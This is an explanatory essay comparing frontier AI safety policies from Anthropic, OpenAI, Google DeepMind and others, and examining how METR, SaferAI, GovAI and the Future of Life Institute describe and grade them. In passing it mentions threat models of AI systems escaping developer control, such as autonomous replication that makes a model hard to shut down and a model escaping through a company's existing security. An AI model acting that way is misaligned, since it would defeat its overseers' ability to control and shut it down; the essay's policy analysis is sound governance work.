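# Describing and grading frontier AI safety policies, and whether common practice becomes the benchmark

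## What frontier safety policies are and why people compare them

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The risks include help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that their developers can no longer control. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, before California and the European Union made rules about them.

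Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company should use its frontier safety policy to outline its risk management practices and justify the claim that they keep risk at an acceptable level. A company could do the first without the second, which is partly why people argue about how good these policies are.

Frontier safety policies are built on conditional promises. If a model turns out to have a given dangerous ability, the company promises to have given protections in place before it goes any further. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal from a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, illustrates this with biological weapons. If a language model could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory work that today takes an expert, the developer would need to make sure that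 nobody, including its own staff, could get that help from the model. It would also need security strong enough to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because a thief could get around the restrictions. If the developer could not prevent the misuse, it would not be allowed to deploy the model, even internally. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and develop no further models with such abilities until its security was strong enough.

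METR argued for this design on the grounds that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what to do if dangerous abilities appear. If the tests are accurate, which METR acknowledged is a big assumption, development stops where those abilities appear and continues where the worry was overblown.

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical, the top cybersecurity threshold in its framework. Among other things, this threshold covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI strengthened the protection of Astra's weights and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

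OpenAI acted there because it could not rule out the capability, though it had not shown that the capability was present. Such uncertainty may be usual. After two and a half years with its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the same tests were too weak to show that the risk was high.

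### The four main components

The "if" half of the conditional is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, and that help goes materially beyond what public research or existing tools offer.

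The "then" half usually has two parts. One is model weight security, which means measures to prevent theft of the weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels for models that reach its critical thresholds. It also allows the company to judge a different level adequate, for instance one that matches the security of other models with similar capabilities.

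Deployment mitigations are safeguards that limit misuse of a model once people can use it. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keep classifiers running on models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These classifiers screen what users type and what the model answers. Under the policy, only trusted users can be exempted from this screening.

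Accountability measures are the internal and external oversight meant to ensure that a company follows its policy. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation and mitigation process, and the company is developing a channel for employees to report breaches, anonymously if they choose. Anthropic commits to commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, and specifies that the review will not cover substantive outcomes. A company could pass such a review every year even if its policy was too weak.

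METR lists nine common elements, but these four are enough to follow most of the argument about how to compare the policies.

### From one proposal to twelve policies

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 in consultation with several other parties. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy, on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's own proposal went online. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals' framework as the inspiration. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that show low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic left level 4 and above undefined. In that first version,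 it committed to pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever its models' capabilities outran its ability to comply with the corresponding safety procedures. It also hoped that other laboratories would adopt similar policies and then compete to improve safety, in a "race to the top".

METR's proposal included a standard from the start, in the form of a list of what a good policy should cover. A developer should state which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue, which protections are necessary, and how its tests will catch early warning signs. It should be prepared to pause, and outsiders should be able to check that it does what it promised. METR also predicted that third parties would compare and criticise developers' policies, and that the policies would improve as a result. It hoped that regulators would eventually draw on the experience, but warned against assuming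 that they would or should simply copy what companies had written, since outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than developers had imposed on themselves.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

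The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) (AGORA is an archive of AI governance documents), is fairly specific about what the frameworks should contain. Companies should:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them
- describe how they will keep risk within those thresholds, including by securing unreleased model weights
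- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all
- assign internal responsibility for all this, and explain how outsiders such as governments and academics are involved, "if at all"

The commitments are voluntary, and each company decides how high to set its thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Two companies could therefore both comply while tolerating very different amounts of risk. The signatories also affirmed that they would implement "current best practices", such as having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and take emerging best practice into account. This gave companies a formal reason, from 2024 onwards, to look at what others in the industry were doing.

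Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, said in the British government's press release that he expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. A published framework makes that judgement easier, but people still need a standard for what counts as enough.

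By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories by then, but six of the twenty had published no framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Any tally of what "the policies" contain leaves these companies out, so it can make the industry look more uniform than it is.

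The policies also keep changing. By July 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 and Google DeepMind version 3.1. Meta had replaced its original framework, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) had added a separate document on legal requirements while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. METR's December 2025 comparison predates these changes and covers, for example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

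Anthropic's February 2026 revision turned part of its 2023 conditional promise into a recommendation. The company now separates the safeguards it plans to put in place whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Its reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies, which only makes sense if companies consider one another's policies when setting their own.

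### Describing and grading

METR's 2025 comparison found that nine of the twelve policies have capability thresholds. This is a description, and readers can check it against the twelve documents. Any dispute would mainly be over what counts as a threshold. Saying that a policy's thresholds are too vague is a judgement. To defend it, a critic needs a view of how precise a threshold ought to be and a reason for that view, so readers who agree on the description can still disagree on the judgement.

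The nine policies count equally in the total, but they can differ widely. Amazon's is among them, with the weapons threshold described above. So is xAI's, which at the time required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test before it could be deployed. The xAI threshold is much easier to check, but it measures how often a model answers questions it should refuse, which is a poor guide to what the model could do for someone who gets past the refusals. Amazon's threshold is about the danger itself, but it depends on words like "reliably" and "material", which the company will have to interpret when it assesses a model. A reader might reasonably prefer either one.

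Graders do take a position on such matters. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' policies against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They complained, among other things, that thresholds often rest on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions attached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety more broadly, credits five of them with publishing or updating "fuller frameworks" but finds in the same passage that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Both can be true because a policy can gain sections without becoming more likely to stop a dangerous deployment.

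Stelling and colleagues divide the existing literature into descriptive analyses of what the policies contain and evaluative assessments of whether they are adequate. The descriptive analyses, by METR, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), list common elements without scoring any company. The evaluative group consists of the Future of Life Institute's index, the AI Lab Watch project, earlier ratings by SaferAI, where most of Stelling's team work, and two papers that propose grading criteria but do not apply them.

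The sorting is useful, but the categories overlap. Stelling and colleagues also include, as descriptive work, research that identified "common gaps", such as weak governance structures and unclear definitions of thresholds. Calling something "weak" or "unclear" is a judgement, and so is calling an absence a "gap", since that implies something ought to be there.

METR notes beside its index that listing a policy is not an endorsement of its substance, and that it hopes to encourage "dialogue, comparison, and critique". Nine of the policies have capability thresholds and three (those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) do not. This count doesn't show that the nine are better, because a company without thresholds might, in principle, apply strict safeguards to every model it builds, and all nine of the others might have set their thresholds too high. Still, readers will find it hard not to give the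 nine some credit and hold the lack of thresholds against the three. The question is whether descriptions of what companies commonly do become the standard for what they ought to do, so that a company can look responsible mainly by resembling its peers.

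## What a common-elements analysis claims

A common-elements analysis describes what safety policies contain. The fullest example is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR has published in four versions since August 2024. Its main claim is that each component on a list appears in a certain number of policies. Readers can easily check this because most of the document consists of quotations from the policies.

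Before METR could count anything, it had to decide which policies to read, how to divide them into elements, how much a company had to write for an element to count as present, and how many policies had to share an element for it to be "common". It made many of these choices when there were only three policies to compare.

### From three policies to twelve

METR published the first version on 29 August 2024, covering the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It listed eight components that all three policies shared, so "common" at this point meant unanimous. Magic, a company that builds AI models for coding, also had a policy by then, but METR mentioned it only in a footnote.

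Leaving Magic out may have changed the list. One of the eight components was full capability elicitation, which means testing that brings out everything a model can do. When METR included Magic in 2025, it did not find this component in Magic's policy. If the earlier analysis had covered all four policies and still required every policy to contain a component, elicitation would probably not have qualified.

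In November 2024 METR updated the report to include a new version of Anthropic's policy, and kept the same three companies and eight components. By March 2025 there were nine more policies, including Magic's, and METR investigated whether they "incorporate the same components we previously identified". This is a sensible way to update a report, and METR was open about it and noted that every policy is distinct. But because the list of components came from the first three companies, the count of common elements left out anything that only the newer policies shared. For example, Cohere and NVIDIA both cover unlawful discrimination, which METR recorded only in a separate table of the risks each company addresses.

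METR did change the list slightly, however. It renamed "covered threat models" as "capability thresholds" and split the conditions for halting development and deployment into two elements, which increased the total from eight to nine. It also loosened two definitions. In August 2024, METR defined model weight security as an outline of the security "needed at different levels of AI capabilities", and it defined deployment mitigations in a similar way. By March 2025, it defined model weight security only as measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights, and deployment mitigations only as measures to stop them using dangerous capabilities.

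The older definition included the central promise of these policies, that protections get stronger as models become more dangerous, but the newer one doesn't require it. Cohere's entry under weight security lists network controls, multifactor authentication and restricted staff access, which all apply regardless of what its models can do. Cohere clearly meets the new definition, but it would be hard to argue that it meets the old one.

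In December 2025 METR reviewed the twelve policies again, using newer versions where companies had issued them, and added relevant provisions from the European Union's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53. The table gives the counts from both 2025 versions of the analysis. The last column excludes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because the list came from their policies and all three still have every element.

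| Element | What METR looks for | March 2025 (of 12) | December 2025 (of 12) | December 2025, later policies only (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Model weight security | Measures against unauthorised access to the weights | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 12 | 9 |
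| Halting deployment | Commitment to stop deploying if mitigations are not ready | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Halting development | Commitment to stop developing if mitigations are not ready | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Capability elicitation | Intention to test for a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Evaluation frequency | Concrete timelines for when and how often to test | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Accountability | Intention to set up internal and external oversight | 10 | 12 | 9 |
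| Updating | Intention to update the policy periodically | 12 | 12 | 9 |

Capability elicitation appears in only four of the nine later policies. It is still on the list because METR sets no minimum number of policies for an element to count as common. The looser standard also affects the December conclusion, in which METR writes that "nearly every policy" describes capability thresholds, although a quarter don't.

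The number of policies that include an element is also a poor guide to how much the element matters. Elicitation is the least common element, yet much of the rest arguably depends on it. A model might do badly on a test of weapons knowledge only because its developer has trained it to refuse such questions, so testers try to remove the refusals and give the model tools and expert prompting. Without such efforts, METR warns, tests may significantly underestimate what a model can do. If a test misses a dangerous capability, the company may not realise that the model has crossed a threshold, and the stronger safeguards that depend on the threshold would then not apply.

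### What counts as present

METR defines some of the nine elements more strictly than others. The two halting elements require "commitments" and evaluation frequency requires "concrete timelines", but elicitation, accountability and updating require only "intentions". A company can therefore get credit for those three elements by stating what it intends to do.

METR also applies the stricter definitions fairly generously. Under halting development, it counts Anthropic and NVIDIA equally toward the total of eight. The passage it quotes from the version of Anthropic's policy then in force says the company would pause training if a model needed a higher security standard that was not yet in place. The sentence it quotes from NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't specify what would make a pause necessary or who would decide.

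OpenAI's entry under halting deployment is further from a commitment. In the passages METR quotes, an internal advisory group can find safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept "any residual risks". Under the policy METR quoted in August 2024, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after mitigation. A rule like this isn't necessarily better, since it depends on the scoring being right. But replacing a rule with a decision procedure is a substantial change, and it leaves METR's count the same.

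METR does not count Magic's policy among the nine that include halting deployment. Yet it quotes Magic elsewhere as writing that, if tests detect the capabilities it is worried about, mitigations "will be required" before it makes a model widely available. METR does count Naver's policy, which says the company should deploy AI systems only if their safeguards have proven effective. The two statements seem to differ little, and another reader might well have counted ten policies.

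In December, the number of companies counted as having the accountability element rose to twelve out of twelve. METR defines this element as involving both internal and external oversight, but the passage from Naver describes only internal bodies that pass risks up to the board, and the passage from Google DeepMind covers only sharing information with governments and other outside organisations. The count therefore shows that every company has written something about oversight, but not that every company has covered both kinds.

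The count for updating is also twelve, and the entries again vary widely. Microsoft promises to discuss explicitly every six months how its framework may need to improve. Naver says it will update its framework continuously to keep up with changing circumstances. Magic's passage is mostly about raising the performance threshold at which its commitments apply, if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe. This change would need approval from Magic's board and might be reasonable, but it would loosen the policy, so a company can have this element and use it to weaken all the others.

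Some of the changes between March and December seem to come from METR reading the same text differently. Across all nine elements, the total rose from 84 to 89 out of a possible 108. The passages quoted in December suggest that METR added six entries and removed one:

- Cohere gained deployment mitigations
- NVIDIA gained halting development and accountability
- Meta gained evaluation frequency
- xAI gained halting deployment and accountability, and lost evaluation frequency

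xAI had replaced a draft with a full policy in the meantime, so its entries may have changed because its policy did. But METR's index of policies shows no update for Cohere, NVIDIA or Meta. If this is right, four of the five extra points come from METR's reading and only one from anything a company did. Anyone who compared just the totals could easily conclude that the industry had improved its policies over those nine months.

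### How finely to divide a policy

The two halting elements show how much the counts depend on how the elements are divided. In December, nine policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. If METR had kept these as a single element, as in 2024, it would have had to decide whether a policy needed both to count. Eleven policies have at least one, but only six have both. The same passages can therefore correctly give a count of six, eight, nine or eleven.

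Splitting an element can also give a company credit twice for the same text. For Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft, METR quotes the same passage from the company's policy under both halting elements. Microsoft's passage is a single sentence, in which the company promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

Other researchers divide the same kind of document very differently. The UK paper discussed below uses three broad areas, while Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria. Nearly every company will have something in each of the three areas, so the industry will look uniform, whereas companies judged on 65 criteria will look much less alike and most will have obvious gaps. A reader can't learn much about the policies from either impression without knowing how the researchers divided them.

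METR's list also changes when companies drop something. In August 2024, METR named four dangerous capabilities that all three companies addressed, including autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running. METR explained that such a model could be difficult to shut down and noted that the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries had discussed the risk in a joint statement that May. By March 2025, METR had moved autonomous replication to a list of capabilities that only some companies evaluate. By December, METR quoted only Magic's threshold for it, and OpenAI had put it among areas that need more research before the company can set thresholds.

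METR reported all this accurately, and the companies may have had good reasons, for instance that other thresholds already cover much of the danger. But the capability stopped being common because companies stopped setting thresholds for it, and a list of common elements would have changed the same way if their reasons had been bad.

### When a list also recommends

Some lists of practices are partly evaluative from the start. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a paper from what is now the UK AI Security Institute, summarises what companies, governments and researchers think about how to write an effective safety framework. It identifies emerging practices in risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

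This differs from METR's approach in two ways. METR counts what companies have published, so its list cannot include an idea that no company has adopted. Buhl and colleagues also draw on governments and researchers, so a practice could in principle qualify because experts recommend it. By using the word "effective", they also commit to some view of what works. METR could include an element it thought was useless if companies had written it into their policies, but it would be odd to do this in a guide to writing an effective framework.

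Buhl and colleagues describe safety frameworks as "novel and rapidly developing". They offer their paper both as an overview of work so far and as a starting point for discussion and innovation, so a company that treated the practices in it as a finished checklist would be ignoring the second purpose.

The word "emerging" can make it hard to tell description from recommendation, because an emerging practice might be one that more companies are adopting or one that experts find promising. The UK government was already using the word in 2023, when there were hardly any frontier safety policies to summarise. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which accompanied a request for companies to publish their policies, set out nine processes and described the contents as "promising ideas and emerging processes and practices". This was mainly advice on what companies might put in their policies.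 By October 2026 the UK's AISI had become more direct. Its post on technical best practice gave its own view of the technical practices "most urgently needed" at frontier AI companies, and that view doesn't depend on how many companies already follow them.

The industry's own account falls somewhere in between. In *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, refers to an "emerging consensus" about the function and core components of these frameworks. It also acknowledges that only a handful of firms had published one, and calls for more research and established guidance. "Core" is a stronger word than "common" because it suggests that a framework needs the component. A component can be common simply because companies copied it from one another or because the Seoul commitments include it.

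### What a count can show

The quotations are probably the most useful part of METR's report because they show how much policies differ within a single element. For example, six companies have a threshold for models that automate AI research. OpenAI's lower threshold applies when a model helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Amazon's applies when a model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. A model could reach OpenAI's threshold long before Amazon's, but each company counts once under capability thresholds.

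A single entry can also be valuable, because it shows that at least one company was willing to make a given promise. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it would run an initial assessment at least every six months on the models its framework covers. If another company objects that a fixed testing schedule is impractical, critics can ask why Microsoft was able to promise one. But the entry doesn't show that Microsoft keeps to the schedule, or that every six months is often enough.

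A missing element is harder to interpret. Naver is the only company without an entry for model weight security. This gap may be serious, because someone who stole the weights could get around Naver's deployment mitigations. But Naver may protect its weights well without describing this in its safety framework. When METR compares the policies with the new regulations, it warns that it may have overlooked a relevant passage or that a company may keep separate compliance documents.

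Counting the policies that contain an element also doesn't show that the element may matter less for some companies than for others. Magic and G42 put off their most intensive testing until their models approach certain levels of performance. If a G42 model does worse on relevant public tests than another developer's model that is known to be below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This could sensibly save effort for a company behind the frontier, but it wouldn't help the company with the most capable model, which has no stronger model to compare its own with.

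The counts also go out of date. Meta has replaced the framework that METR counted, and the replacement had reached version 2.1 by October 2026, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper on AI safety.

A count also cannot show that an element works when it is present. In METR's December count, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have capability thresholds and accountability measures. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticized the same five companies' newer frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. METR had checked only whether the companies had thresholds and oversight at all, while the institute wanted particular kinds.

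Judging whether the institute is right to want these kinds requires knowing how much risk remains with and without them, and how much is too much. METR notes that there is no consensus on an acceptable level of risk, so anyone who wants to grade the policies has to get a standard from somewhere else.

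## What a grade claims and where its standard comes from

Graders of frontier safety policies have taken their standards from quite different places.

The easiest place to find a standard is in the industry's own documents. In *Scaling AI Safely* (2024), the Federation of American Scientists assessed the first policies of Anthropic and OpenAI against nine criteria, which it had adapted from METR's original proposal and from those same two policies. The companies had therefore helped write the standard they were graded against. They still fell short of it, partly because the Federation, in line with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also wanted developers to state how likely and how severe a harm they would accept. Neither company had done so.

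The Federation of American Scientists also drew stricter conclusions from the companies' wording than the companies had. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached "critical" risk, it would add enough mitigations to bring the risk down to "high" at most. But its definition of critical autonomy included a model that could escape through the company's existing security. The Federation objected that other mitigations would be useless against such a model, and that a more robust policy would not let a company train one that came close. This argument depends on whether the mitigations would work, not on what other developers promise, and a grader can build a whole rubric around that test.

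### Whether the policy would work

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from GovAI, proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators. The criteria cover whether a policy would keep risk at an acceptable level if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can be confident of either.

| Criterion | What graders judge | Indicators |
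|---|---|---|
| Credibility | How likely the policy is to keep risk acceptable if followed | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
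| Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible are able to do the work | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the policy | Expert review, implementation audits |

Graders give the policy a letter from A to F on each criterion. An A means any improvement would be marginal and the company's effort is clearly in proportion to the stakes. A C means the policy satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement, and an F means almost every part needs work.

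Credibility is the criterion closest to what most people want to know. Suppose a company promises to run classifiers on any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A grader would first look for a causal pathway from the feared misuse, through the test that detects the ability, to the classifier that blocks dangerous answers. The grader would then look for evidence that each step works, ideally from controlled experiments, and finally check whether relevant experts find the pathway believable. Alaga and colleagues treat expert agreement as weaker evidence than experiments because experts may be biased.

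They also say that credibility is "not necessarily linked to existing best practices", so their approach clearly differs from a common-elements analysis. For example, they suggest that the ideal policy might be closer to not training frontier models at all until someone can formally verify that they are safe. If that were right, a company could follow every practice that experts currently recommend and still deserve a poor grade.

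The word "acceptable" is hard to apply because there is no agreed level of acceptable risk. Alaga and colleagues define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill at least 10,000 people or cost society at least $100 billion, figures they admit are somewhat arbitrary. But they don't say how small the chance of such a catastrophe should be. Two graders could agree that a policy leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of one each year, yet one could give it a B and the other an F.

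Because the policies are so new, graders would also often lack the experimental evidence preferred under the criterion. They would have to rely on expert opinion instead, and experts may well judge a policy partly by what they are used to seeing. Common practice also affects the grade for robustness, since one indicator is whether the company revises its policy to reflect "the state of the art and industry best practices".

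Alaga and colleagues gave letter grades to five imaginary policies in a sample table but did not grade any real ones. They suggested that others could apply the rubric through expert surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. Audits would be slow and would need the company's cooperation, but they may be the only good way to grade some criteria. An outsider with only the published policy can't tell whether a safety team has enough staff or whether managers reward people for following the rules.

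### Borrowing from older industries

Stelling and colleagues compared each policy with established practice in other dangerous industries, so they did not have to predict whether it would work. Their 65 criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the standards of such industries to frontier AI. Murray is an author of both papers.

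Campos and colleagues complain that the companies' policies generally don't build on the risk management literature or even refer to it, and that they depart from its norms "without clear justification". This puts the burden on a developer to explain why it does something differently from the operator of a nuclear plant. One of the 65 criteria is whether a company justifies any significant departure from the risk tolerances of other industries, and all twelve companies scored 0% on it.

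The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, which includes looking for unknown risks and working out how a known one could lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance and turning it into measurable thresholds
- risk treatment, which covers security, deployment mitigations, measures against loss of control, and monitoring
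- risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks

Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. For example, one criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every type of risk. Google DeepMind scored 10%, the score for a policy that barely acknowledges the topic, because it tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without explaining what that meant. xAI scored 50% because it set a tolerance for misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack) but none for loss of control. Meta scored highest, at 75%, for listing the catastrophic outcomes it would try to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

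Meta scored higher than xAI because it covered more types of risk, although xAI's figure is easier to check. That is reasonable for this criterion, since the checklist allows a company to state its tolerance as a scenario. Separate criteria cover numerical tolerances. No company scored above zero on the most demanding of these, which requires a tolerance stated entirely as a probability and an amount of harm, such as a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

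Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark "aspirational" because of criteria like this, and they don't claim that the industry could meet all of them today. They chose a high standard on the grounds that regulators, investors and the public may expect these policies to provide the same assurance as risk management does in other dangerous industries. A low score therefore means that the policy, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management, but not that the company could easily have scored 100%.

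The team counted only the safety policies as evidence, whereas an earlier version of the ratings, from 2024, used everything a company had published. They reasoned that a policy is a formal commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once, and that using everything would favor companies that publish a lot. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". On some criteria, a company can earn the same marks either by showing that its own safeguards are sufficient or by having a third party verify them.

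The graders have some ties to the industry. SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, and that policy then came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can look for signs of favouritism.

### Asking a panel

The Future of Life Institute relies much more on individual judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies for its July 2026 index. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. The panel grades six areas, including safety frameworks, but not every expert grades every area.

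For this area the institute borrows SaferAI's four dimensions and some of its evidence, but not its scores. The reviewers read each company's commitments on the four dimensions, along with legal provisions that the institute supplies as background. They then choose a letter grade without fixed weights for the dimensions. An A stands for a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds and strong accountability, a C for a basic one that lacks clear thresholds or details of governance, and an F for no credible framework. The scale is absolute, so in principle every company could fail. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averages them.

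| Company | Safety frameworks grade, July 2026 | Some of the reviewers' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Most detailed policy, but a retreat from its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leadership can override the internal safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | C | Sound choice of security levels, but unclear who makes decisions |
| Meta | C- | Strong threat modelling, but undisclosed thresholds |
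| xAI | D | Some useful thresholds, but no defined decision-maker or oversight body |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D- | No published policy, but a dedicated safety team |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No published policy, but a dedicated safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | No published policy |
| Mistral | F | No published policy |

The grade does not depend only on a company's safety policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one, but the reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and graded them only one step below xAI, which does have a policy. This may be reasonable if the aim is to judge how seriously a company manages risk, since a good safety team could easily be worth more than a weak document.

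The panel's freedom also lets it respond to things that nobody thought to put in a checklist. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat on its own framework had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". A rubric that scores each policy separately does not measure how one company's policy affects the others.

### Borderline scores and unequal criteria

All three groups of graders admit that their scores depend on judgement. Alaga and colleagues expect people to struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart, particularly in the middle of the scale, and so to grade inconsistently. They consider this "partly a feature rather than a bug" because it may be hard to specify in advance exactly what a good policy contains. Stelling and colleagues say reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

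Another team could easily have given OpenAI and xAI the same score for whether a company has put at least some probabilities on its risk tolerance. The graders gave OpenAI 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, even though it gave no probability. They gave xAI 0%, though it also put figures on deaths and damage without giving a probability. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as xAI not addressing loss of control.

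Stelling and colleagues reply that two further researchers reviewed all the scores for consistency, and that readers who disagree can consult over 100,000 words of published reasoning. That reasoning usefully lets readers challenge individual scores. But the process doesn't show how much two teams working separately would differ, because one researcher made the first pass on each dimension and the others reviewed the result.

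The Future of Life Institute has several people grading the same evidence, so it could show how much they disagree. But it keeps individual grades confidential and publishes averages with selected comments. A company with a C might have received a C from everyone, or a mixture of As and Fs. Alaga and colleagues suggested that surveys of experts could report the variance along with the average, and this seems like an easy improvement.

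Another objection is that some criteria matter far more than others. Alaga and colleagues give the example of a policy that scores an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else. It would be clear, well staffed and thoroughly audited, but it wouldn't keep anyone safe. They set no weights, and for this reason advise against a single overall grade, though they expect readers to average the letters anyway. In a footnote, they suggest multiplying weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a very low score on any of the three would drag down the total. But the weights wouldn't affect how policies rank, because doubling every policy's effectiveness score, for example, would double every total. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise it to a power instead.

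Stelling and colleagues do use weights, based on their own view of what matters for risk management, which readers may not share. For instance, measures against loss of control make up 30% of one half of risk treatment, or less than 4% of the total score, while the structure of a company's decision-making makes up over 6%. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger from advanced AI would find this hard to accept. But the weights are public, so readers can change them and recalculate the score. They can't do this with the panel's grades, because each reviewer weighs the evidence privately.

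### Whether a young industry should meet old standards

Holding AI companies to standards that other industries took decades to develop may seem unfair. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field, and that managing AI risk well may require methods that don't exist yet. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar point about its own criteria in 2024. It wanted companies to put numbers on their thresholds, but warned that too much quantification too early could lead developers to follow checklists that soon became obsolete instead of using their judgement.

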